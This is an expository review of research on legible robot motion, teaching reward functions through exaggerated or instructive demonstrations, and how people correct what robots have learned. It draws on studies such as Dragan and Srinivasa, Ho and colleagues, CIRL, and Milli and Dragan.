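A person who knows a robot's objective exactly may still not know where it is going. Suppose a delivery robot has to drive ten meters down a hall before turning into one of two facing doors. The most efficient route is the same for both doors until the robot turns, so even a perfect reasoner who started out undecided would still give each door a 50 percent chance until then.

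When the efficient paths to two goals differ only slightly, how much an observer can learn about the goal depends on how strictly they expect the robot to be efficient. In the earlier scene with two objects one unit apart, an observer ten times as strict would give the correct object a probability of 0.77 halfway through a straight reach, instead of 0.53. Someone certain that the hand always moves in a straight line could infer the goal from its initial direction, but few people have such firm expectations about a robot arm. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that typical planning programs produce short, efficient trajectories, so this ambiguity is common.

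A complete objective would include the value of each object, so someone who knew it might be able to work out the robot's goal before the robot moved. People seem to consider both costs and rewards when they watch others. *The naïve utility calculus* proposes that they infer the two together, and its model fits their judgments about agents moving through complex scenes better than simple models of goal inference do.

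However, this helps only if the goal follows from the objective. A household robot that fetches whatever its owner asks for may have an objective that values all the cups equally. Someone who didn't hear the request has to infer the goal from the robot's motion, even if they know exactly how the robot weighs speed against spilled coffee.

### When a detour has two explanations

If people infer costs and goals together, a movement that makes the goal clearer can mislead them about the objective. Suppose a robot is heading for the right-hand of two doors, and the direct route to either door crosses a patch of rough floor. Crossing the patch costs this robot 1, and going around it on the right costs 2. An efficient robot would cross, but this one goes around because the detour shows early that it is heading for the right-hand door.

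The person watching doesn't know what the patch costs and considers 1 and 3 equally likely. They assume that the robot is noisily rational and is only trying to keep its costs low. Once it has gone through the right-hand door, they know its goal and can ask how likely the detour was under each cost:

P(detour | patch costs 1) = e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.27

P(detour | patch costs 3) = e⁻² ÷ (e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.73

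The person at first thought both costs were equally likely, so one detour raises their belief that the patch costs 3 from 50 to 73 percent. They have learned the right goal, but their belief about the objective has become less accurate. If the robot makes the same detour on every trip, the error grows, and the person is 88 percent sure that the patch costs 3 after two detours and 95 percent sure after three.

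An observer who is unsure of the cost of crossing the patch also learns less about the robot's goal. Suppose the same detour would cost 4 on the way to the left-hand door. While the robot is going around the patch, an observer who knows that crossing costs 1 gives the right-hand door a probability of 85 percent. An observer who thinks crossing could cost 1 or 3 gives it only 76 percent, because a robot heading for the left-hand door might also take the detour if crossing cost 3.

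Someone who suspected that the detour was a signal would make a smaller mistake. If they thought there was a 50 percent chance that the robot would make the detour just to show its goal, regardless of the patch's penalty, seeing one detour would raise their belief in the higher penalty only from 50 to 58 percent. If they were certain the robot would do this, they would learn nothing about the floor from the detour.

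People are less likely to see a movement as a signal when something physical could explain it. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed participants a moving dot that stood for a person walking. Participants rated how likely the walker was to be trying to communicate with someone watching from above. Unusual paths seemed much less communicative when physical barriers could explain their shape. The average rating was 4.64 out of 7 without barriers and 2.99 with them, and a repeat of the experiment gave similar results.

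A patch of rough floor gives people a reason for a robot's detour other than signaling. Even without such a reason, they may not see a legible path as a signal. Royka and colleagues' model overestimated how communicative people would find paths that wandered inefficiently toward one part of the screen. At first, those paths could have been ordinary trips to a destination. Repeating a movement made it look much more communicative, but a robot that circled the patch three times would waste more time than the signal could save.

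The participants were judging a human walker, and people might interpret a robot's odd movements differently. For instance, they might blame a strange detour on poor programming and not recognize it as a signal. A robot could avoid some of the confusion by announcing that it exaggerates its movements. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) found in *Communication in Action* that people interpret a human demonstrator's actions differently when they know the demonstrator is trying to communicate.

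### Teaching people how the robot moves

Another way to prevent the confusion is to use examples to teach people the robot's cost function before it starts to exaggerate, since legible motion assumes they already know it. An observer who had learned from ordinary trips that the patch costs 1 would be surer that the robot was heading for the right-hand door and would not conclude from the detour that the patch was costly.

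In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested how well people can learn what to expect from a robot. Roboticists usually do the reverse and have the robot learn from demonstrations how people expect it to move. But beginners find it difficult to give good demonstrations, and the calculations become unmanageable for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa instead left the robot's cost function unchanged and tried to adapt the observer to it. The function penalized long joint movements and paths close to obstacles.

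The researchers had 25 people watch videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle on a table, and told them to try to learn how the robot moved. The bottle could stand in any of 15 positions, spaced 15 centimeters apart. People saw the reaches to 13 of these positions, from the simplest to the most complex.

Before and after the lesson, everyone took the same test of six scenes. In each, they saw where the bottle stood, imagined how the arm would reach for it and described the movement. Then they watched three reaches and chose the one that matched what they had expected, or none. The paths differed by at least 20 centimeters at the hand or elbow, enough for a wrong prediction to matter to someone working next to the robot.

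People recognized the robot's actual reach 62 percent of the time before the lesson and 77 percent of the time afterwards (p = 0.0035). Random guessing among the three reaches would have been right 33 percent of the time. After the lesson, people got only 84 percent right in scenes they had watched during it. They also did well when the bottle stood in a familiar position but the arm started from a different place or had another obstacle to avoid. They did no better than before the lesson when the bottle stood in the two positions it had left out, which were at the limits of the task. Most people were still confident that they could predict the robot, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7.

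The lesson worked less well when the robot moved less naturally. For another 24 people, the researchers changed the cost function so that the robot used its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do when they reach. Accuracy rose from 34 percent, about what guessing would give, to 48 percent. In some of the test scenes, one of the other choices was the more natural reach from the first experiment. After the lesson, people in those scenes chose the natural reach 48 percent of the time and the robot's actual reach 43 percent of the time. Their expectations had changed, but they still found the natural motion slightly more likely.

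Dragan and Srinivasa compared lessons with 13, 21 and 29 reaches, again using the less natural motion, with 25 people in each group. People were no more accurate after 21 reaches than after 13, and they were less accurate after 29. The researchers suggest that people who saw many reaches may have formed a general but inaccurate rule and paid less attention to individual cases, though they acknowledge that the drop may have been due to chance.

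Well-chosen examples might have kept helping. The researchers spaced the bottle positions evenly across the table rather than looking for the scenes that would reveal most about the cost function. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the lesson partly as repetition, which is only the first step in a theory of learning that researchers have tested in classrooms. The next step is contrast, in which learners see an example alongside something that doesn't fit the concept. A person might watch HERB reach for a bottle and then see a reach for the same bottle that HERB would never make. People rarely see such counterexamples in practice.

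In other respects, the conditions favored learning. People studied a single task with a single arm, and they watched the videos to learn. Having taken the test beforehand, they may also have known what to look for. Dragan and Srinivasa expect similar limits for people who simply get used to a robot at home or at work.

Knowing how a robot moves can also make people careless. In a final experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them when it reached for the bottle. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimeters closer than before. Half of them were now too close to be safe, including five of the eight who had learned the natural motion and three of the eight who had learned the less natural one. The effect of familiarity on how many people stood too close narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).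 Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

In all these experiments, people knew which bottle the robot was reaching for and had to predict its path. A collaborator watching a legible reach has to infer the goal from the path instead. Dragan and Srinivasa did not test whether people who had learned the robot's ordinary motion would recognize its goal sooner when it exaggerated its movements.

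## Exaggerated behavior as a way to teach a reward function

Legible motion helps an observer tell which of a few possible goals a robot is pursuing. Applying the same calculation to possible reward functions instead of goals produces behavior that distinguishes the robot's reward function from the alternatives. A robot that teaches this way deliberately behaves suboptimally, whereas a robot that teaches by selecting examples always shows its optimal behavior in well-chosen scenes.

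### A list of possible reward functions

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022) call their version a policy-legible Markov decision process, or PoLMDP, in *Guess what I'm doing*. A Markov decision process is a standard model of acting step by step. It lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, where each action may lead and what reward it brings. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The PoLMDP adds a list of N candidate reward functions, one of which is the agent's own.

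The agent then replaces its ordinary reward with a legible reward:

r_leg(s, a) = exp(β Qₙ(s, a)) ÷ [exp(β Q₁(s, a)) + … + exp(β Q_N(s, a))]

Q₁(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect under the first candidate reward function if it took action a in state s and acted as well as possible afterwards. The other Q values are defined the same way for the other candidates, and n marks the agent's own reward function. An action scores close to 1 when it is good under the agent's own reward function and bad under all the others. β sets how strongly differences between the Q values affect the score.

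Suppose a robot on a grid is penalized 1 for each step and has to reach door A, which is three cells to the left and three cells up. Door B is three cells to the right and three up. The shortest route to A takes 6 steps, whether the robot first moves up or left. A robot going to B would need 6 steps if it moved up first and 8 if it moved left first. With β = 1, moving up has a legible reward of 0.5 and moving left has one of 0.88, so the robot moves left first and still reaches A in 6 steps.

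The observer in this model judges each action without considering earlier ones. This keeps the planning nearly as simple as in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the method works even when actions have uncertain results. However, the formula compares the candidates' totals directly, so those totals need to be similar. If door B brought 10 units of reward and door A only 1, either first move in the example would look like a move toward B.

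In simulations, Faria, Melo and Paiva found solutions faster with this method than with other leading methods, and the behavior was just as legible. They also used the legible behavior as demonstrations for an IRL learner, and ran a user study in which people had to infer a mobile robot's goal from its actions.

The formula also allows candidate reward functions that differ in how many steps avoiding a patch of mud is worth, but a study about goals doesn't show whether people could tell such candidates apart.

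### Adding clarity to the ordinary reward

A PoLMDP agent cares only about being understood. Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, keep the agent's ordinary reward and add a penalty for being unclear:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

Here π is the policy the agent is following, and P(π | s, a) is the probability an observer would assign to that policy after seeing the agent take action a in state s. The logarithm is zero when the observer would be certain of the right policy, and it falls as the observer becomes less sure. α sets how much reward the agent will give up to be clear. If one action would leave the observer 88 percent sure of the right policy and another 50 percent sure, an agent with α = 1 would give up to 0.57 units of reward to take the clearer one. The penalty mostly affects states where the agent's preferred action would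 also be likely under other policies.

The list of candidates can include policies with no end state. Persiani and Hellström trained a simulated agent to travel through tunnels, collecting 1 point for each cell of its own color and losing 10 for hitting an obstacle. They then put it in tunnels with several colors, where an observer would have to work out which color it was after. They expected the legible agent to avoid the other colors, even though they carried no penalty.

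*The Mirror Agent Model* restates the method as part of a more general design, in which the robot's model of the observer has the same structure as its model of itself. In the paper, Persiani and Hellström report what happened in the tunnels as α increased. The reward columns show their ratios for how much reward the agent's path would earn for each color.

| α | Reward for its own color | Reward for the other colors | Tunnels completed | Legibility score |
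|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent made its goal much clearer while collecting almost as much reward for its own color. Above α = 1, its goal became only a little clearer and it hit obstacles more often. The observer was a copy of the agent's own network, so it knew exactly what an agent seeking each color would do. It also had to learn only which color the agent was seeking, because every candidate reward function gave a colored cell the same value relative to an obstacle.

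A robot can also use the same measure to choose what to say about its plan. In a user study, people guessed a robot's goal much sooner when it started with the steps that were most informative for the observer model than when it described the plan in order or in reverse. On average, the most informative steps were the ones that directly brought about the goal.

### Legible teammates

A detour that shows the observer the goal can save effort overall if the observer also has to act. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two agents that have to meet at an exit only the leader knows. If the leader takes the shortest route, two exits look equally likely for the first five steps, so the follower has to trail behind, and together they need 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can cut across,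 and the total falls to 16.

In their method, the leader keeps its ordinary reward and earns extra for moves that bring the follower's belief closer to the truth. They object that a PoLMDP requires the best policy for the current objective during training, which is hard to supply while the other agents are still learning.

In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested PoLMDP leaders in two simulated games. In the first, a leader and a follower had to collect six food items in an order known only to the leader, and both had to be there to pick up each item. When the leader was legible, followers recognized the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest grids and at most one step sooner on the smaller grids. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two.

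The second game had two hunters chasing seven prey. On a 10-by-10 grid, the hunters caught all the prey in about 90 steps with a legible leader and 113 with an ordinary one. On larger grids, the legible leader did not reduce the number of steps, although on the 15-by-15 grid the follower still recognized the target sooner. Faria and colleagues suggest that an ordinary leader's direct approach gives the prey less opportunity to cluster. The followers in both games were programs that used Bayes' rule to choose from a list of targets.

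### When the weights can take any value

A list of candidates becomes impractical when the reward function has several weights. With the 10,000 possible objectives in the earlier driving example, a PoLMDP would have to compute the best behavior for each one before it could score an action. A finer list would also make the true objective look less legible, because it would add candidates that lead to nearly the same behavior, even though mistaking one of them for the true objective would do little harm.

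Exaggeration can also go wrong in a way that doesn't show when the observer considers only a few possible weights. The robot that carries coffee past a laptop chooses its distance d to minimize d² + w/d, where w is the weight on closeness. It would normally pass at 1 unit if w is 2, and at half a unit if w is 0.25. If the true weight is 2 and the observer knows it must be one of these two values, the same kind of calculation as for legible reaches gives the true weight a probability of 62 percent when the cup passes at 1 unit. The probability rises to 80 percent if the robot swings out to 2 units.

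Now suppose the observer thinks the weight could be any positive number. A path that swings 2 units wide of the laptop is the best path for a weight of 16, so the observer's best guess is eight times the true weight. If the robot had passed at 1 unit, the best guess would have been right.

Exaggerating to steer an observer away from one wrong answer steers them toward another, just as bending a reach away from an object on one side of the target brings it closer to the object on the other side. Exaggeration can show that the robot cares about the laptop, or cares more than someone thought, but it can't show how much unless the observer knows how far to discount it. A demonstrator can also depart from efficient behavior by showing more things, without exaggerating any one trade-off, as people who teach by demonstration often do.

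### How people teach by showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), compared people who were just doing a task with people who were also showing it to someone else. Their model of a teacher starts with an observer who assumes ordinary, noisily rational behavior. The teacher chooses trajectories according to what this observer would conclude:

P(ξ | R, showing) ∝ P(R | ξ)^α

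P(R | ξ) is the probability the observer would assign to the true reward function R after seeing the trajectory ξ, and α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most informative trajectories. When the reward function only specifies a goal, legible motion maximizes P(R | ξ).

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told about half of them to reach the goal and the others to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the model predicted that showing would change the route. People showing the goal to a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people told only to reach it. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people showing the goal swerved more often, perhaps to signal that they were heading directly for it.

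The second experiment was about objectives. Another 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a yellow tile worth 10 points. Each color could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty per visit, which made eight possible reward functions. The demonstrators knew which colors were safe. The showing group also knew that another person would watch them, apply what that person had learned to a different grid, and earn the demonstrator a bonus.

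People who were doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it visited more kinds of safe tile and stayed on colored tiles when they could have used plain white ones. They also revisited tiles more often, with an average of 1.38 repeat visits compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. A loop through orange and cyan doesn't help someone reach the yellow tile, but it shows that both colors are safe. The two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps didn't lose points. A robot making the same loops would use extra time and battery power.

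Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to an ordinary IRL program, which assumed that the demonstrators were just doing the task. Instead of choosing from the eight reward functions, the program could assign each color any weight of zero or less. It still came closer to the true weights when it learned from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. Visiting more colors therefore helped with a continuum of weights, whereas a wider swing around a laptop would not have.

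In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues had new people watch 464 demonstrations from the tile task and judge which colors were safe. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing. Telling some observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate had a smaller effect, raising the odds by a factor of 1.14.

Another experiment tested whether people would take risks to teach. Green tiles sometimes made the player jump two cells instead of one, and landing on a red tile lost the player 10 points. Jumps were either "strong", working three times out of four, or "weak", working one time out of four. Of the 80 demonstrators, those who had to show whether their jumps were strong or weak jumped more often, even when they might land on red. A player who tries to jump over a red tile evidently expects the jump to work, so an observer who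 considers the player's intention can learn even from a failed attempt.

Another 320 people watched these games. The odds of identifying the jumps correctly were 2.31 times as high when the demonstrator was showing. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate made no difference this time.

### Instructive demonstrations

The showing group behaved as if teaching the observer were part of the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives this behavior from a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on an objective that only the person knows. The person is therefore willing to give up some reward now if doing so teaches the robot to serve them better later.

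In their example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly more valuable. Someone thinking only of their own output would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total. A robot that assumed this was the person's best choice would conclude that staples are more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their output is worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's output by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

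This calculation shows when the sacrifice is worthwhile. Two staples from the person and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each from the person and 50 of each from the robot are worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is better than making staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by the same reasoning, better than making paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

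For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the teacher a simpler rule. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the learner looks for weights that would produce the feature totals it has seen:

Choose the ξ with the highest θ · φ(ξ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(ξ)‖²

The term θ · φ(ξ) is the reward of the demonstration. The vector φ_θ contains the feature totals the learner would expect on average from someone with the true weights, and the squared term measures how far the demonstration is from them. η sets how much the teacher cares about that difference. The researchers explain that measuring how much reward the learner would lose by acting on the weights it inferred would be better, but takes much more computation.

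They tested the rule on a grid with several areas of high and low reward, using 500 random sets of weights between −1 and 1. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the learner found out little beyond where that area was. An instructive demonstration also visited other good areas, which helped the learner estimate the true weights more accurately and lose less reward when it acted by itself. This held with both 3 and 10 features.

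The learner did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's behavior. If it expected perfect behavior, it couldn't distinguish between the many weights that would have led to the same demonstration, and it learned nothing if it expected random behavior. All the teachers in this experiment were programs with an accurate model of how the learner would interpret their behavior.

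### Literal and pedagogic learners

An observer may take instructive behavior literally. Someone who thinks the office worker was just making the most valuable supplies will believe that paperclips and staples are worth exactly the same. The coffee example shows how large such an error can be. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that the opposite mistake, taking literal behavior as instructive, is worse.

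In one example, a person walks to a destination while a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person, who takes any good route, is equally likely to use either. A pedagogic person, who wants to teach the robot, would always use the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether grass is forbidden and sees the person take the pavement. If it interprets this literally, its belief that grass is forbidden rises from 50 to 67 percent. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. This assumption lets the robot learn more from a teacher, but it can also make the robot certain of something false if the person isn't teaching.

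Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which the two share the same payoff. If U is the payoff, then

U(teacher, pedagogic learner) ≥ U(teacher, literal learner) ≥ U(doer, literal learner) ≥ U(doer, pedagogic learner)

With a teacher, the pedagogic learner does at least as well as the literal one because its interpretation is the best response to teaching. With a literal learner, the teacher does at least as well as the doer because teaching is designed to improve on ordinary behavior for that learner. With a doer, the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic one because the literal interpretation is the best response to ordinary behavior.

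The proof partly answers the objection. A literal learner learns at least as much from a teacher as from someone just doing the task, if the teacher correctly predicts how the learner will interpret the behavior. A person who swung the cup wide around the laptop would break this condition if they thought the robot was choosing between two weights when it was considering every possible weight.

The condition also explains why the rough-floor detour described earlier can mislead people about the robot's objective. The detour's payoff depends only on what people believe about the robot's goal. For the robot to teach people its objective, the payoff would also have to depend on what they believe about that objective.

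Milli and Dragan checked their result with the tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues. As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot learning from people who were doing the task was less accurate than a literal robot learning from people who were showing it. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though not significantly.

Part of the reason may be that people don't all teach the same way. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the people in the showing group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mix doesn't explain the whole result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90 percent. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that better predicted people's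 demonstrations did not help.

Human learners may be less vulnerable than the pedagogic robot. In *Communication in Action*, observers who were told that the tile demonstrator was trying to communicate became slightly more accurate. The paper found no significant evidence that this gain depended on whether the demonstrator really was trying to communicate. People may draw weaker conclusions from a missing signal than a program that strictly applies the pedagogic model does.

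### When the robot is the teacher

In much of this work, a person teaches a machine. The calculations are the same when the roles are reversed, so a robot could also choose instructive behavior for a person. But Milli and Dragan's proof assumes that the learner draws the best possible conclusions from the behavior it expects, and people who watch robots often don't. Only the middle step of the proof holds without this assumption: teaching does at least as well as ordinary behavior with a literal observer, as long as the robot's model of that observer is accurate. The proof no longer guarantees the ranking of the two mistakes.

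As a teacher, a robot has the advantage that it can teach the same way every time, unlike the mixed group of people in the tile task, and can announce what it is doing. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult put a magnetic block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paperclips if the adult had first said "Look, watch this". Without the announcement, their effort did not detectably depend on whether the adult had seemed to place the block deliberately or drop it by accident.

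Robots and people often perceive a scene differently, but demonstrations seem to work fairly well despite this. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that such mismatches harmed teaching through language more than teaching through demonstration. But demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information, and the exact weights in an objective are that kind of information.

The closest evidence that exaggerated behavior can teach people an objective comes from the tile experiments, in which both the teachers and the observers were human. The people who watched PoLMDP behavior had to identify goals. No robot in these experiments exaggerated its behavior to teach people how it weighs one feature against another.

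A robot that did so would also have to make clear when it had stopped teaching. Otherwise, someone who had learned to read its behavior as teaching might see it take the pavement on an ordinary errand and conclude that it must never cross the grass.

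## What helps a person correct what a robot has learned

A robot that has learned to carry coffee may head for the wrong cup, or pick up the right cup but carry it too close to a laptop because it has learned to give too little weight to avoiding the laptop. Ways of showing what a robot has learned differ in which of these mistakes they reveal and how much they help a person correct them.

Teachers mostly rely on a robot's behavior to judge what it has learned, which can mislead them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of these studies, the robot learned nothing, but scripted movements and gaze made it look responsive, and people still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing for it.

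### Stepping in while the robot moves

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed shapes in holes of the matching color. They could grab the arm at any time and guide it elsewhere. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from these corrections, but it followed preplanned paths. Half the participants supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75 percent of its 64 trials without help. The others supervised one that would have succeeded in 25 percent. Within each half, ten people saw legible motion, ten saw predictable motion, and ten saw motion that hid the goal by first heading toward other holes.

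The researchers found no evidence that legible motion helped people notice a mistake sooner, though it should have, or that it helped them judge which movements needed correcting. Even the motion that hid the goal did not make their judgments significantly worse.

People may have had no reason to decide early. With legible motion, they typically stepped in with 16 percent of the path left for the competent robot and 4 percent left for the other. By then, a direct path also shows where the arm is going. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found the same habit in data from 120 people doing this task. Many waited until the end of the movement, and early corrections made up only 6.5 percent of the data. A model that predicted when people would step in did worse without information about how efficient the path was or how directly the arm was heading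 for the right hole. Wang and colleagues do not list legibility among the features that mattered.

The kind of mistake may also have mattered. In half of the planned failures, the robot was heading for a spot near the right hole rather than a hole of the wrong color. A path that clearly points to the red hole does not show people that the block will land just beside it.

The robot's competence did affect the timing. People corrected the competent robot sooner than the less competent one, by about 1.2 seconds with legible motion and about 0.8 seconds with predictable motion. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

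The paper also reports that people failed to correct 11.3 percent of the less competent robot's mistakes and only 2.8 percent of the competent robot's. These figures do not match the number of corrections it gives. The less competent robot had 1,440 planned failures. If people had missed 11.3 percent of them and made as few unnecessary corrections as the paper reports, they would have made about 1,290 corrections in total, but the paper gives 1,411.

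The totals make sense if the researchers accidentally switched two measures and 11.3 and 2.8 percent are the shares of uncorrected movements that failed. People would then have missed 4.1 percent of the less competent robot's mistakes and 7.1 percent of the competent robot's, which would reverse the published conclusion. The published rates of unnecessary corrections, 2.0 and 9.8 percent, seem to have a similar problem. Legibility did not significantly affect any of these measures.

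The only sign that legible motion affected the quality of corrections was unfavorable. When the less competent robot moved predictably, people who pushed harder tended to place the shape slightly more precisely (a correlation of 0.18), but this relationship was almost absent when the robot moved legibly (0.01). The difference has a p-value of 0.0075, but adjusting for all 11 comparisons in the paper would raise it above 0.05. With ten people in each condition, the study could also have missed a real benefit of legible motion.

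### Revealing the robot's guess about the user's goal

Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick must keep deciding whether to steer, while a supervisor can wait to see where the arm ends up. Liu and colleagues designed legible shared autonomy mainly for people with motor impairments. The robot guesses from the joystick which object the user wants and adds its own movement to the user's. If the user wants a tissue and a cup stands in nearly the same direction, a direct movement doesn't show whether the robot has guessed right. The user may keep steering when they could let go, or notice a wrong guess too late.

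The robot therefore uses legible motion to show its guess about the user's goal. At each moment, it compares several directions close to the most direct one and chooses the action a with the highest

λL(a) + Q(a)

Q measures progress. It is the distance that would remain to the guessed goal after the action, with a minus sign, so it is higher when the robot ends up closer. L measures clarity:

L(a) = log [P(a | guessed goal) ÷ P(a | most easily confused goal)]

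These probabilities describe how a noisily rational user would act. If someone who wanted the tissue would be three times as likely to choose an action as someone who wanted the cup, L is about 1.1. If both would be equally likely to choose it, L is zero. λ sets how much clarity counts compared with progress. At λ = 1, the robot would take the clearer of these two actions even if that left it as much as 1.1 units farther from the tissue. Scoring one action at a time lets the robot respond to the joystick immediately, without first planning a whole legible path.

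The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal. The user's share of the combined movement starts at 60 percent and can fall to 20 percent. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. When each of their 15 main trials paused halfway, they said whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They rated the robot from 1 to 10 in separate trials.

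| Weight on clarity (λ) | Felt the robot had understood | Identified the robot's guess | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Without the clarity term, people identified the robot's guess barely more often than by chance. The moderate setting brought most of the improvement, and some people found the robot too assertive at the highest setting.

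Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes standing 8 centimeters apart. With legible motion, they moved the joystick 27 percent less, but the average task took 12 percent longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91). That may be worthwhile for someone who finds steering tiring. The researchers measured people's understanding of the arm's guesses only in the simulation, because stopping the real arm halfway to ask questions could have been unsafe.

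The measured benefit was mainly that people stopped steering when they didn't need to. Neither experiment tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to see, but the robot would also have its largest share of control. A user who noticed it wrongly heading for the cup might have to correct it while controlling only 20 percent of the combined movement. Both experiments also used only two targets, not a crowded table.

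### Watching what the robot has learned

Seeing the robot's current goal does not tell a teacher how it will behave next time. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) tested whether watching the learned behavior would help. In the study, 26 people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid to a preferred goal if it could get there within a certain number of moves, and otherwise to a second goal. People gave five demonstrations per round, from which an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program inferred a reward function.

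After each round, one group watched five runs showing what the robot had learned. A program chose the runs so that successes and failures appeared in about the same proportion as across the whole grid. The other group taught without seeing any runs. Both groups saw a score showing the share of starting points from which the robot reached a goal.

After the last round, everyone predicted the robot's next move from five positions and its destination from five starting points. Those who had watched the runs got an average of 4.00 moves and 4.80 destinations right, compared with 3.31 and 3.9 for the other group. They also taught the robot better. All of them brought its score to 100 percent, but four people in the other group never did. One participant who watched the runs noticed that the robot "was having trouble from the other side" of the grid. A participant who saw only the score gave up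 because it had stopped changing.

People who watched the runs did not feel they understood the robot any better. Lee and colleagues found the same with practice tests. Gu and colleagues lost six participants' destination predictions through a processing error. Most participants rated their experience with robotics at 4 or higher out of 7, so beginners might benefit less, or need the runs more.

The runs were better suited to revealing gaps in the teaching than wrong weights. The robot counted as successful if it reached any goal the person had demonstrated, so once the person had demonstrated both goals, a robot that always chose the less preferred one could have scored 100 percent. A teacher can also easily overlook a cup passing slightly too close to a laptop, while a robot that never arrives has obviously failed.

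It also matters which runs a teacher sees. Gu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Sena and Howard in which watching the robot improved teaching only when the runs showed how well it coped with new starting points. Runs from starting points that the teacher had already taught or had personally chosen did not significantly help. Teachers evidently cannot always tell where to look for a mistake, which is a reason for the robot to choose the scenes.

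### Naming the problem in words

A robot could also say what it is unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot first compares the teacher's demonstrations. If the cup is upright in all of them, the robot concludes that the teacher paid attention to the cup's angle. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the robot names that distance and asks for new demonstrations. In scenes with irrelevant objects, a language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to an apple.

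The researchers compared words with behavior by having 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. Everyone knew the four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, keep away from the laptop, and keep away from people. The robot's existing demonstrations neglected either the laptop or the person. Before each set of three new demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, performed one run of what it had learned, or named the neglected feature. Every participant tried all three versions.

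The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations changed the robot's reward, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible rewards in the test. With no guidance, the reward fell by 0.018. After people had watched a run, it fell by 0.016, which was not significantly different. When the robot named the feature it had neglected, the reward rose by 0.021, a significantly better result than in either other condition. People who had watched the run often misidentified that feature.

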